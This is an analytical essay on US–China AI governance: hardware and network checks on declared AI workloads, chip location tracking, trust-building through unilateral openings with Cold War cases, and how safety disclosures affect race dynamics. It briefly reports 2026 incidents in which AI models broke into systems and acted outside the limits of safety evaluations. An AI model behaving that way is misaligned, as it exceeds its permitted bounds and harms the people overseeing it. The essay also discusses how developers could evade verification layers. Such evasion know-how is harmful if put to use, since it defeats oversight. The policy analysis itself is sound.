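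Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that the method erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. From tests on a server with H200 chips, Amodo estimates that a unit with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes to wipe its memory, or more than 24 hours to wipe its disks as well. Disks slow down badly during long writes, and one advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. A company could hardly take its servers out of use for a day at a time, so Amodo is looking at ways to wipe disks in parallel or keep them outside the monitored servers.

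Amodo had to correct its first figures, which had left out part of the security requirement. An outside attacker testing the system might have found the same mistake, but few such tests have taken place. Lucid reports that Amodo's own review of the field rates the security of the recomputing machines, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". Test attacks on the recomputing step had not started.

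*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current flowing into an H200 chip, measured on Amodo's equipment, to check what a developer says the chip is doing. This kind of sensor doesn't read any data, so a developer might accept it more readily than a data tap.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with human sources in six layers. If states fully developed any one layer, they could in principle use it alone to check compliance. The table adds an example of how each layer could make up for a failure elsewhere.

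| Layer | How it works | What it could catch if another layer failed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Small departures from the declared work that outside sensors are too crude to notice | Features exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic with the declared work | Signed chip records that someone has forged | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
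| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much work the chips did | Extra work whose traffic avoided the taps | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A hidden site that has no taps or sensors | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees | A violation that no employee volunteers to report | Could start soon |
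| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | A violation that staff conceal from inspectors | Already in use |

The two layers that could start soonest, a whistleblower programme and interviews, are hard to rate. The programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the three technical layers would probably remain possible to evade until researchers made substantial progress. Amodo's review suggests that much of this work still has to be done.

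The checks have to establish whether the developer described its declared work truthfully, whether the declared model meets the standard, whether anything undeclared is running in the known data centres, and whether there are any hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught, so adding more layers of checks does not help if they all cover the same thing.

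Suppose the checks catch 90% of violations under each of the first three questions but only 30% of hidden data centres. A careful cheat would then build a hidden data centre and face a 30% risk of being caught. Improving the first three figures to 99% would leave that risk unchanged. A second check for hidden data centres would raise it, but only if it could succeed where the first one fails. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, for example, could both fail if the developer used a small, loyal team.

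### Chips that enforce an agreement

The hardware described so far only reports what a developer did. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could also stop the developer from breaking rules that both governments had approved. A secure processor would sit next to the AI chip, possibly inside the same tamper-proof case, and check the chip's work against those rules. "Flexible" means that the governments could update the rules later.

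The United States and China might agree to run a large model only after evaluators had signed its test results. A secure processor in each chip would check for a signed result with the model's fingerprint and block the chip if there was none. If all new chips had such a processor, a hidden data centre would be much less useful, because its chips would still enforce the rules.

Whoever controls the approvals could shut down the rival's data centres. One safeguard that Baker and colleagues discuss is to require several parties to approve any enforcement. Under another, a small set of the developer's own chips would issue the approvals, and the rival would monitor all communication with those chips. Beijing could then see which American clusters were running without being able to switch them off.

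These guarantees are much further from use than taps on outside cables. Earlier proposals relied on tamper-proof servers that lock themselves, while a 2025 version by Petrie and Aarne is closer to a network tap. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around their chips, and no one yet knows how to make a chip fully tamper-proof. New AI hardware takes years to reach the market, as Cankaya notes, and the millions of chips already in use would not have the feature.

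### Who made the chip

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips. When an American developer shows Beijing a test report signed by an Nvidia chip, Beijing has to consider whether Nvidia might have helped forge it, willingly or under orders from Washington. Washington would have the same doubt about a report signed by a Huawei chip.

A passed test is weaker evidence if the result might have been forged or the model might have been swapped. This is true even if the enclave worked perfectly, because an analyst in the rival state cannot know that it did.

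The chip's nationality also affects whose secrets are at risk.

| Chip | Model | Will the rival believe the report? | What the chip's home state might obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | Beijing has reason to doubt it | Beijing's test questions |
| American | Chinese | Washington has less reason to doubt it | The Chinese model's weights |
| Chinese | Chinese | Washington has reason to doubt it | Washington's test questions |
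| Chinese | American | Beijing has less reason to doubt it | The American model's weights |

A report is most believable when the chip comes from the receiver's own country, but the developer then has the most reason to fear that its weights will be stolen. Plover's developer could convince Washington more easily with an Nvidia chip than with a Huawei one, but Beijing might forbid the developer to load its best model into an enclave on an American chip.

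Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers, so that each party can choose which report to believe. Suppose one enclave uses an Nvidia chip and the other a Huawei chip, and each chip has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. If Washington requires a pass from both, a forgery succeeds only when both chips are compromised, and the chance of that is 1%. But one compromised chip is enough to leak the weights or the questions, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%, up from 10% with a single chip.

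Beijing's suspicion of American chips is already public. In July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator published no technical evidence but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or a kill switch.

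The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to do this, using inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The American semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the time, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence bill.

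A location check can time a chip's answer to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a signed answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Someone who had smuggled the chip to Shanghai could delay the answer but could not make it arrive sooner. The check depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, because a smuggler who copied the key could answer from a computer in Singapore. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats such methods mainly as a tool for enforcing export controls.

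Nvidia has since acted without waiting for the law. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made location-checking software compulsory for emerging cloud companies outside the United States. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports.

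These checks could help Washington account for chips that might otherwise end up in a hidden Chinese data centre. But they look to Beijing like the tracking its regulator complained about, and they give Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips. The more Chinese developers use domestic chips, the more of their safety reports will be signed by hardware that Washington does not trust.

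Taps and recomputation avoid some of this problem because each side can use its own computers, but both sides would need engineers able to check the shared parts. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop on this work, where about 40 participants found almost nobody in mainland China preparing such checks for a treaty. The Safe AI Forum's November 2026 paper, written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, suggests that this has begun to change. If Chinese engineers helped design and attack the next pilot, Beijing would have its own reasons to believe the results.

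## Opening up alone: the effect on trust

Joint pilots and network taps need the consent of both governments. A government that cannot get its rival's consent can still open up alone, for instance by publishing its companies' AI failures or inviting the rival's evaluators to test a model. The rival promises nothing in return, but the government hopes that the rival will believe more of what it says and become more willing to cooperate. The rival's trust will rise by an amount that depends mainly on whether an untrustworthy government would have opened up too.

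### A game of trust

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) examines when costly signals can reassure states that distrust each other, and he developed his answer in a 2005 book. In his model, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a willing partner than exploit it, and an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. In AI, cooperating might mean holding back a risky model while the rival does the same, and exploiting might mean releasing the model while the rival waits. The table gives invented payoffs.

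| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| It exploits the other | 3 | 4 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| The other exploits it | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Washington is trustworthy and thinks with probability p that Beijing is too. A trustworthy Beijing would cooperate and an untrustworthy one would not. On average, Washington gets 4p − 2(1 − p) by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) by refusing, so it should cooperate if

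4p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 3p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.75.

At 0.6, Washington refuses even if Beijing is in fact trustworthy. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which states that mean each other no harm end up in conflict because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions.

Now Beijing invites American evaluators to test Plover. If 80% of trustworthy governments and 30% of untrustworthy ones would do this, Washington's belief rises from 0.6 to

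0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.80,

and it cooperates. But if 60% of untrustworthy governments would also open up, perhaps because Plover is not their most important model, Washington's belief reaches only 0.67 and it still refuses. From a prior of 0.6, an opening has to be at least twice as likely to come from a trustworthy government as from an untrustworthy one. From a prior of 0.3, it has to be seven times as likely.

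Washington can learn something about Beijing from Beijing's invitation, but Beijing learns nothing about Washington in return. Beijing may remain too suspicious to cooperate until Washington opens up too.

Kydd's central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why they should. Both types lose equally when a partner exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type passes up a gain when it cooperates. A first step of the right size should therefore distinguish the two types.

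In the full model, the states play twice, and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. An untrustworthy state may cooperate in the first round to set up a betrayal in the second. With the payoffs above, this stops being worthwhile once the first-round stakes exceed 3p ÷ (3 − 2p) times the second-round stakes. A trustworthy state will risk cooperating as long as the first-round stakes are no more than 3p ÷ (3 − 4p) times the second-round stakes.

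| Initial belief that the other state is trustworthy | Smallest first step that deters a fake | Largest first step that a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% of the main stakes | 150% |
| 30% | 38% | 50% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 11.5% |

Kydd concluded in 2005 that trustworthy states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", because there is always some size of first step that works. But the more the states distrust each other, the smaller that step has to be and the easier it is to misjudge.

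Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played a version of this game for money. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often after a first round with middling stakes, as Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves in the first round when it was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth double, so cooperation was better evidence of trustworthiness at the higher stakes.

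However, the effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one in three, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even after a first round with medium stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, not governments, but they knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments never do. A government facing deep distrust should expect an opening to build less trust than the theory predicts.

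### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state in an arms race should announce a series of modest concessions and carry them out over time, whether or not its rival reciprocates. He called this method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. The state invites the rival to reciprocate each concession, and varies the concessions so that it does not become too weak in any one area. It rewards the rival for reciprocating and retaliates if the rival takes advantage.

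A series of openings can build enough trust for cooperation even when a single one would not. Suppose Washington starts with a 0.3 probability that the other government is trustworthy. One opening that 80% of trustworthy and 30% of untrustworthy governments would make raises that probability to 0.53. A second opening of the same strength raises it to 0.75, just enough for cooperation. But this assumes that the second opening is new evidence. If every untrustworthy government that faked the first would also fake the second, Washington should learn nothing more from it. Varying the openings helps because a government that can easily fake one kind may find another kind harder to fake.

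Psychologists tested parts of the method in laboratory games in which two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Dean Pruitt found in 1968 that people repaid generosity more fully when the giver had sacrificed more. In 1973 Svenn Lindskold and Russell Bennett found that people were more likely to return concessions from a powerful partner, possibly because a weak partner's generosity looks like an attempt to win favour. In later experiments, Lindskold found that concessions worked better when the player making them explained that the aim was mutual cooperation. There was less evidence for other parts of Osgood's advice, such as varying the steps.

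Supporters of GRIT often cite President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, so they might have reached a treaty without his announcement.

To apply the method to AI, Washington could first publish a count of the incidents in its secret model tests, then release the questions from a test it no longer uses, and then invite Chinese evaluators to examine an older American model. It would announce the dates in advance and keep to them even if Beijing called the first step propaganda. A count of only the incidents already reported in newspapers would be a poor start, since any government could publish one.

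### Four Soviet openings

The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev provides the best-documented cases of a secretive state opening up or restraining itself without a bargain. The first was a halt to nuclear tests that began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Papers Past's *Reagan not ready yet* reports that President Reagan refused to join, saying that the Soviet Union was ahead in modernising its weapons, and instead invited Soviet experts to watch an American test. In a December statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House pointed out that Moscow had broken an earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in several weeks, and said that the United States needed to test to maintain its deterrent.

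The Soviet Union had not tested for four months, but according to Time, the administration began to listen only when Gorbachev wrote on 5 December that American inspectors would be welcome on Soviet soil if the United States also stopped testing. Although the offer was vague, Reagan then suggested that experts from the two sides meet to discuss verification.

Gorbachev kept extending the halt in nuclear testing. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought the August 1986 extension was mainly for the benefit of Reagan's Western critics. They also noted that Gorbachev took unusual trouble to justify it to a puzzled Soviet public, which suggests that it did him some political harm at home. By December, the United States had conducted 24 tests during the halt, according to Moscow's count (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear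 Arms Tests*, 1986). The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The second opening brought American scientists to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recalls how remarkable it was that Moscow might invite verification on its own territory. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 to set up three earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main test site. By late summer, its scientists were operating instruments at three places around the Soviet site.

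The project had more effect on Congress than on the White House. On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest American tests, and NRDC credits the vote to moderates who thought the project might mark a change in the Soviet attitude to verification. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law. The administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device.

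The third opening was a visit in September 1987 to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required radars that give early warning of missiles to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood deep inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow said it was for tracking satellites. *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that three American congressmen, four staff members and two scientists spent four hours there and took about 1,000 photographs. They found shoddy construction, no protection against a nuclear blast and at least two years of work still to do, and concluded that the radar did not yet violate the treaty.

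The State Department called the visit "a small but welcome step" but no substitute for verification. That December, Reagan told Congress in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987) that the visitors' observations "in no way" changed the American assessment. Gorbachev had also announced a one-year halt to construction, but Reagan objected that the remaining work was indoors, where it would be hard to tell whether it had stopped.

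The administration was right about the violation. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, by Zimmerman, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the treaty also covered unfinished radars. A Soviet note published by George Washington University shows that Vitaly Katayev, an official in Moscow, admitted internally in December 1986 that the radar's direction contradicted the treaty. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (Fisher, 1989) reports that Moscow was admitting this in public by November 1989.

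Yet the visit did provide useful evidence about the radar's military danger. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who went to Krasnoyarsk, concluded that the radar could give early warning but could not direct a battle against incoming missiles. "We found that Krasnoyarsk is not a threat, although it is a violation," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* (1989). Moscow had opened the site to support a false claim about its purpose. It could instead have admitted the violation and used the visit to show that the danger was small.

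The fourth opening was the largest. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991. He said the cuts did not depend on negotiations (excerpted in Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Address*, 1988).

Savranskaya and Blanton (2008), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, use declassified documents to show that Washington had hardly expected Gorbachev's unilateral troop cut. Weeks earlier, American intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow would prefer mutual cuts. A senior CIA analyst told senators that if his office had predicted a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops a week before the announcement, "we would have been told we were crazy." A former NATO commander called the announcement the most significant step since the alliance's founding.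 But Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, thought it was largely rhetorical and feared that an early summit would help Soviet propaganda. Gorbachev and the new president, George H. W. Bush, did not meet again until December 1989.

| Opening | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1985 | Reagan agreed to discuss verification after Gorbachev offered inspections | American testing continued |
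| Seismic monitoring, 1986 | The House voted for limits on testing | The White House still rejected a test ban |
| Krasnoyarsk visit, 1987 | Visitors saw the radar's limitations | The official finding of a violation |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | Expert and public opinion in the West; some intelligence analysts saw a historic shift | The new administration kept its distance for a year |

### Why the openings worked or failed

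Kydd's theory, which he applies to Gorbachev's strategy in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, explains part of this record. The moratorium was easy to reverse, and Reagan's 1987 report argued that the Soviets had resumed testing so quickly that they must have kept their test sites ready. Removing tank divisions from Eastern Europe took away the means of a surprise attack, which an aggressive government would want to keep. The cuts should therefore have been more convincing than the moratorium, and to many observers they were.

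Sceptics thought that even an aggressive Soviet Union would have made the cuts, because it could no longer afford its army. According to an American intelligence estimate of April 1989, some analysts believed that Moscow wanted a "breathing space" and might become combative again once its economy recovered, while others saw a fundamental change in its aims. In the trust game, the sceptics gave an untrustworthy government perhaps a 60% chance of making such an opening, and the optimists gave it 30%. Both could accept every fact about the troop cuts and still disagree about whether to cooperate. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the optimists were right and that Bush's caution wasted at least a year of arms reductions, but they draw on Soviet documents that nobody in Washington could read at the time.

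Distrust may not have been the main obstacle to a test ban. When Moscow said in December 1986 that it would accept on-site inspections, a White House spokesman replied that the United States had to test its weapons to keep them safe and reliable. That reason would have applied even if Reagan had trusted Gorbachev. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic monitoring because they wanted testing to continue. They also find that the talks on test treaties between 1982 and 1990 changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. The two governments were negotiating by then, so the unilateral steps cannot explain all of that change.

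Even the receiver's allies can find reassurance unwelcome. After the 1988 speech, Italian officials complained to an American envoy that a public less afraid of Moscow would not support defence spending, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). An American official who wants to keep chip controls has a reason to discount a Chinese opening, and a Chinese official whose budget depends on an American threat has a reason to discount an American one.

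Nobody can isolate the effect of any one of the four openings, because they followed one another and overlapped with summits and a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. But Gorbachev's openings often impressed legislators, scientists and the public well before they persuaded the officials in charge, which suggests that a government should decide whom it wants to persuade.

### How openness can reduce trust

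A state can open up sincerely and still leave its rival more worried, because the rival may find real faults. In November 1988 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that publishing the true level of military spending would ruin his new foreign policy. By his own account, the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the United States. He announced troop cuts but kept the spending figures secret.

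The same thing can happen when an American AI developer publishes a report of a serious incident. Suppose Beijing thinks it 60% likely that the developer is honest about its failures and 70% likely that its models meet a safety standard. If 80% of honest developers and 30% of dishonest ones would publish such a report, Beijing's belief in the developer's honesty rises to 80%. But if such incidents happen to 20% of developers that meet the standard and 60% of those that don't, Beijing's belief that the models are safe falls to 44%. If honesty and safety are independent, the chance that the developer is both honest and safe drops from 42% to 35%.

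Trust would fall less if Beijing already assumed that American models had such accidents. Beijing also now has more reason to believe the developer when it later reports that it has fixed the fault.

Openness can also look selective, and observers then pay more attention to what the sender withholds than to what it shows. In February 1987 Soviet officials told the American scientists in Kazakhstan to switch off their instruments for at least three days before testing resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. At Sary Shagan in 1989, another NRDC group saw a laser that the Pentagon had called a threat to satellites, and found it too weak to harm one. But the hosts would not discuss or open their laser research elsewhere, and the Pentagon kept its assessment. A Chinese laboratory that showed visitors Plover but refused to discuss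 its other models could expect a similar response. It would do better to announce beforehand what it was keeping closed and why.

An opening by one state also changes how people read the other's silence. In the trust game, if Washington had expected an invitation and Beijing made none, its belief that Beijing was trustworthy should fall from 0.6 to

0.6 × 0.2 ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30.

Before either side opened up, nobody expected openness, so its absence meant little. Once American companies regularly publish their failures, American officials may see a Chinese company's silence as concealment, even if Chinese rules or customs explain it. An opening meant to build trust could therefore leave American officials trusting Beijing less.

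The more open country can come under pressure too. After visiting Krasnoyarsk, the congressmen urged their own government to let Soviet experts see similar American radars. The United States had a new radar in Greenland and planned another in England, and Zimmerman thought the Greenland one almost certainly broke the same treaty. If the American government draws attention to Chinese secrecy about AI, it should expect questions about its own unpublished testing framework.

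### The reception of published AI failures

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 could have tested these ideas. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, lists the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models alongside cases in which Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations, so both countries had failures to explain. A rival state can learn about a model from such incidents, but they are evidence of the developer's honesty only if the developer disclosed them willingly, before journalists or victims found them.

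There is no direct evidence of how Chinese officials received the American incident reports, or how American officials received news of the Kimi K3 case. The reactions described earlier concern other things. Dong was responding to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and the standards behind it, and the Chinese foreign ministry was responding to Amodei's essay. When Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in November, he was talking about their use by attackers.

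The closest evidence of how a Chinese expert views an American safety framework is Dong's suspicion that it also served to exclude competitors. Sceptics reasoned similarly about Gorbachev, arguing that an untrustworthy sender would have done the same thing. Dong's suspicion is one scholar's view, and it does not show whether Dong trusted Anthropic more or less before the company published anything. There is no evidence of how officials in either country received the other's incident reports or safety frameworks in 2025.

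The two governments agreed on an incident channel in late September 2026, days after Welch argued on 23 September that the growing dangers could give talks a foundation. Published failures may have made cooperation easier, but the governments were also preparing a state visit and wanted results to announce. They could have agreed because the incidents frightened them, without either trusting the other more.

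Researchers could test the effect by adapting Quek's experiment on threats. They would give Chinese and American AI experts the same incident report, varying whether the developer was domestic or foreign and whether the developer or a newspaper had revealed the failure. Each expert would rate the developer's honesty and the safety of its models separately, before and after reading the report. If self-disclosure raised the honesty rating for domestic developers but not for foreign ones, publishing more reports would do little for trust between the two countries, and a government would need to try opening up in a way its rival could check.

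## Opening up alone: the effect on the rival's pace

A rival can check a disclosure, believe all of it and still respond by speeding up. If Washington proves that an American model can break into well-defended networks, Beijing learns about a danger but also learns how far American developers have got.

### Learning how close the race is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which goes well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η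 (eta) is enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

How much a performance lead raises the chance of winning depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when luck matters more, and high near the end.

The paper compares three conditions. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each state knows only its own. In the third, both capabilities are public.

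The effect of public information is easiest to see when the better performer always wins. Suppose both states know that Washington leads by Δ (delta), and Washington chooses safety s. To overtake, Beijing would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets Washington win, it gets (1 − η)s. Beijing therefore gives up only if

(1 − η)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/η.

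If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets Washington develop the technology with full safety. With a lead of 0.45, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 0.09, the chance is 90%. The closer the two states learn they are to each other, the more they cut corners on safety.

When each state knows only its own capability, neither can react to the gap between them. Weak states cut safety the most because they are probably behind, so the main danger is a race between two weak states. When capabilities are public, the main danger is a close race, which is more common. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and the better performer always wins, the formulas give a 13% chance of disaster with private capabilities and 27% with public ones.

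When luck matters more, public information becomes safer than private information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, this happens once m falls below about 6. The condition in which states know nothing is never more dangerous than the private one, though it is hardly realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether two countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, likewise finds that uncertainty about relative capability makes a moratorium stable in more cases.

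Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with events of 1957. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles fast. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so an honest Soviet count might have slowed the Americans down. The launch of the Sputnik satellite had the opposite effect. It showed Washington that the Soviet space programme was further along than it had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project he had neglected. But the boast and the launch both came in October 1957, so their effects are hard to separate.

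Testers have estimated that leading Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind American ones. If such a small lead can decide the race, publishing a precise measure of the gap could make both countries less careful. But nobody has measured how decisive a lead in AI would be, or how hostile the two countries are to each other over AI.

Rivals that learn they are far behind may also not relax, contrary to the theory's prediction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just made one. After a round in which both played safe,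 each step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

The evidence on race position is weak. The patterns were barely statistically significant, and the researchers looked for them only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, a government should not count on a rival to calm down when shown that it is losing.

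### A true warning that speeds up the rival

A laboratory may want to warn of a danger without revealing its progress, but the warning itself can reveal that progress. Haotian Ding, of Renmin University in Beijing, studies this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. One laboratory, the sender, has firm evidence that its model is dangerous, such as an ability to find serious flaws in widely used software. The sender can publish a warning or stay silent, but it cannot fake the evidence. A warning lets defenders fix the flaws. A rival laboratory then decides whether to accelerate its own research. Even if the warning does not mention the sender's progress, the rival can infer something about it, because advanced laboratories make such findings more often.

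| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that a sender with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | The belief that the sender is advanced at which the rival is indifferent about accelerating | 0.4 |
| K_L, K_H | Loss to a less advanced and to an advanced sender if the rival accelerates | 1 and 2 |
| k | The sender's cost of preparing a warning, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to C | C = 5 |
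| b | The sender's gain from a warning, through fixed flaws and any outside reward | 1.4 or 2.1 |
| x | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | To be found |

The value of u depends on the rival's own gains and losses. Suppose catching up is worth 10 to the rival if the sender is advanced and nothing if it is not, and accelerating brings a loss of 4 once the rival knows of the danger. The rival then expects a net gain from accelerating if it thinks the sender is more than 40% likely to be advanced.

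The sender warns if its gain covers both its cost and the loss it expects from the rival's reaction. An advanced sender therefore warns if k is at most b − 2x, and a less advanced one if k is at most b − x. Because k is spread evenly up to 5, the shares that warn are (b − 2x)/5 and (b − x)/5. After a warning, the rival's belief that the sender is advanced is

0.6(b − 2x) ÷ [0.6(b − 2x) + 0.4(b − x)].

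If the rival never accelerated, x would be 0 and this belief would be 0.6, so the rival would want to accelerate. If b is 1.4 and the rival always accelerated, no advanced laboratory would warn, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The only stable outcome is in between, where the belief is exactly 0.4 and the rival is indifferent. Setting the expression equal to 0.4 gives

x = b/2.8.

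The rival accelerates after half of all warnings when the gain b is 1.4, and after three quarters when b is 2.1. Its belief stays at 0.4 in both cases because a larger gain tempts more of the advanced laboratories to warn, but the rival's stronger reaction deters just enough of them to offset the increase.

The share of dangerous findings that end in acceleration would rise from 6% to 13.5%. An official who studied only the published warnings might still conclude that the race had not changed, because there would be more warnings, but from the same mix of laboratories. The belief stays constant only if all rivals have the same costs. If their costs differ, it rises a little, but the rivals' reactions still limit the rise.

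### Why voluntary warnings can still lower the risk

Suppose a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders fix the flaws, and acceleration raises it by 5 points. The sender loses 20 if an accident happens. Without a reward, the sender's gain from warning, b, is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. The table also shows rewards that raise b to 1.4 and 2.1.

| Outside reward | b | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Rival accelerates after | Average effect of a warning on accident risk |
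|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 3% | 8% | 21% of warnings | −1.9 points |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 8% | 18% | 50% | −0.5 points |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 12% | 27% | 75% | +0.75 points |

A laboratory that isn't rewarded for issuing a warning benefits only if the warning makes an accident less likely. It must spend resources preparing the warning, and it loses ground if the rival speeds up in response. It will therefore warn only if the resulting fixes lower the risk by more than the rival's reaction is likely to raise it. Ding concludes that unrewarded warnings lower total accident risk, even though some of them speed up the rival.

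Rewards weaken that guarantee, because a laboratory that wants the reward may warn even when the warning does more harm than good. A small reward can still help by bringing out warnings that laboratories would otherwise withhold, and in this example the safest reward is 0.24. Publicity is also a reward. The head of OpenAI called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic's decision to make the announcement is not evidence that the announcement made the world safer.

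The guarantee also assumes that any accidents the sender might cause would hurt the sender too. An American laboratory that issues a warning to protect its own customers may care little if a rushed Chinese model then harms people elsewhere.

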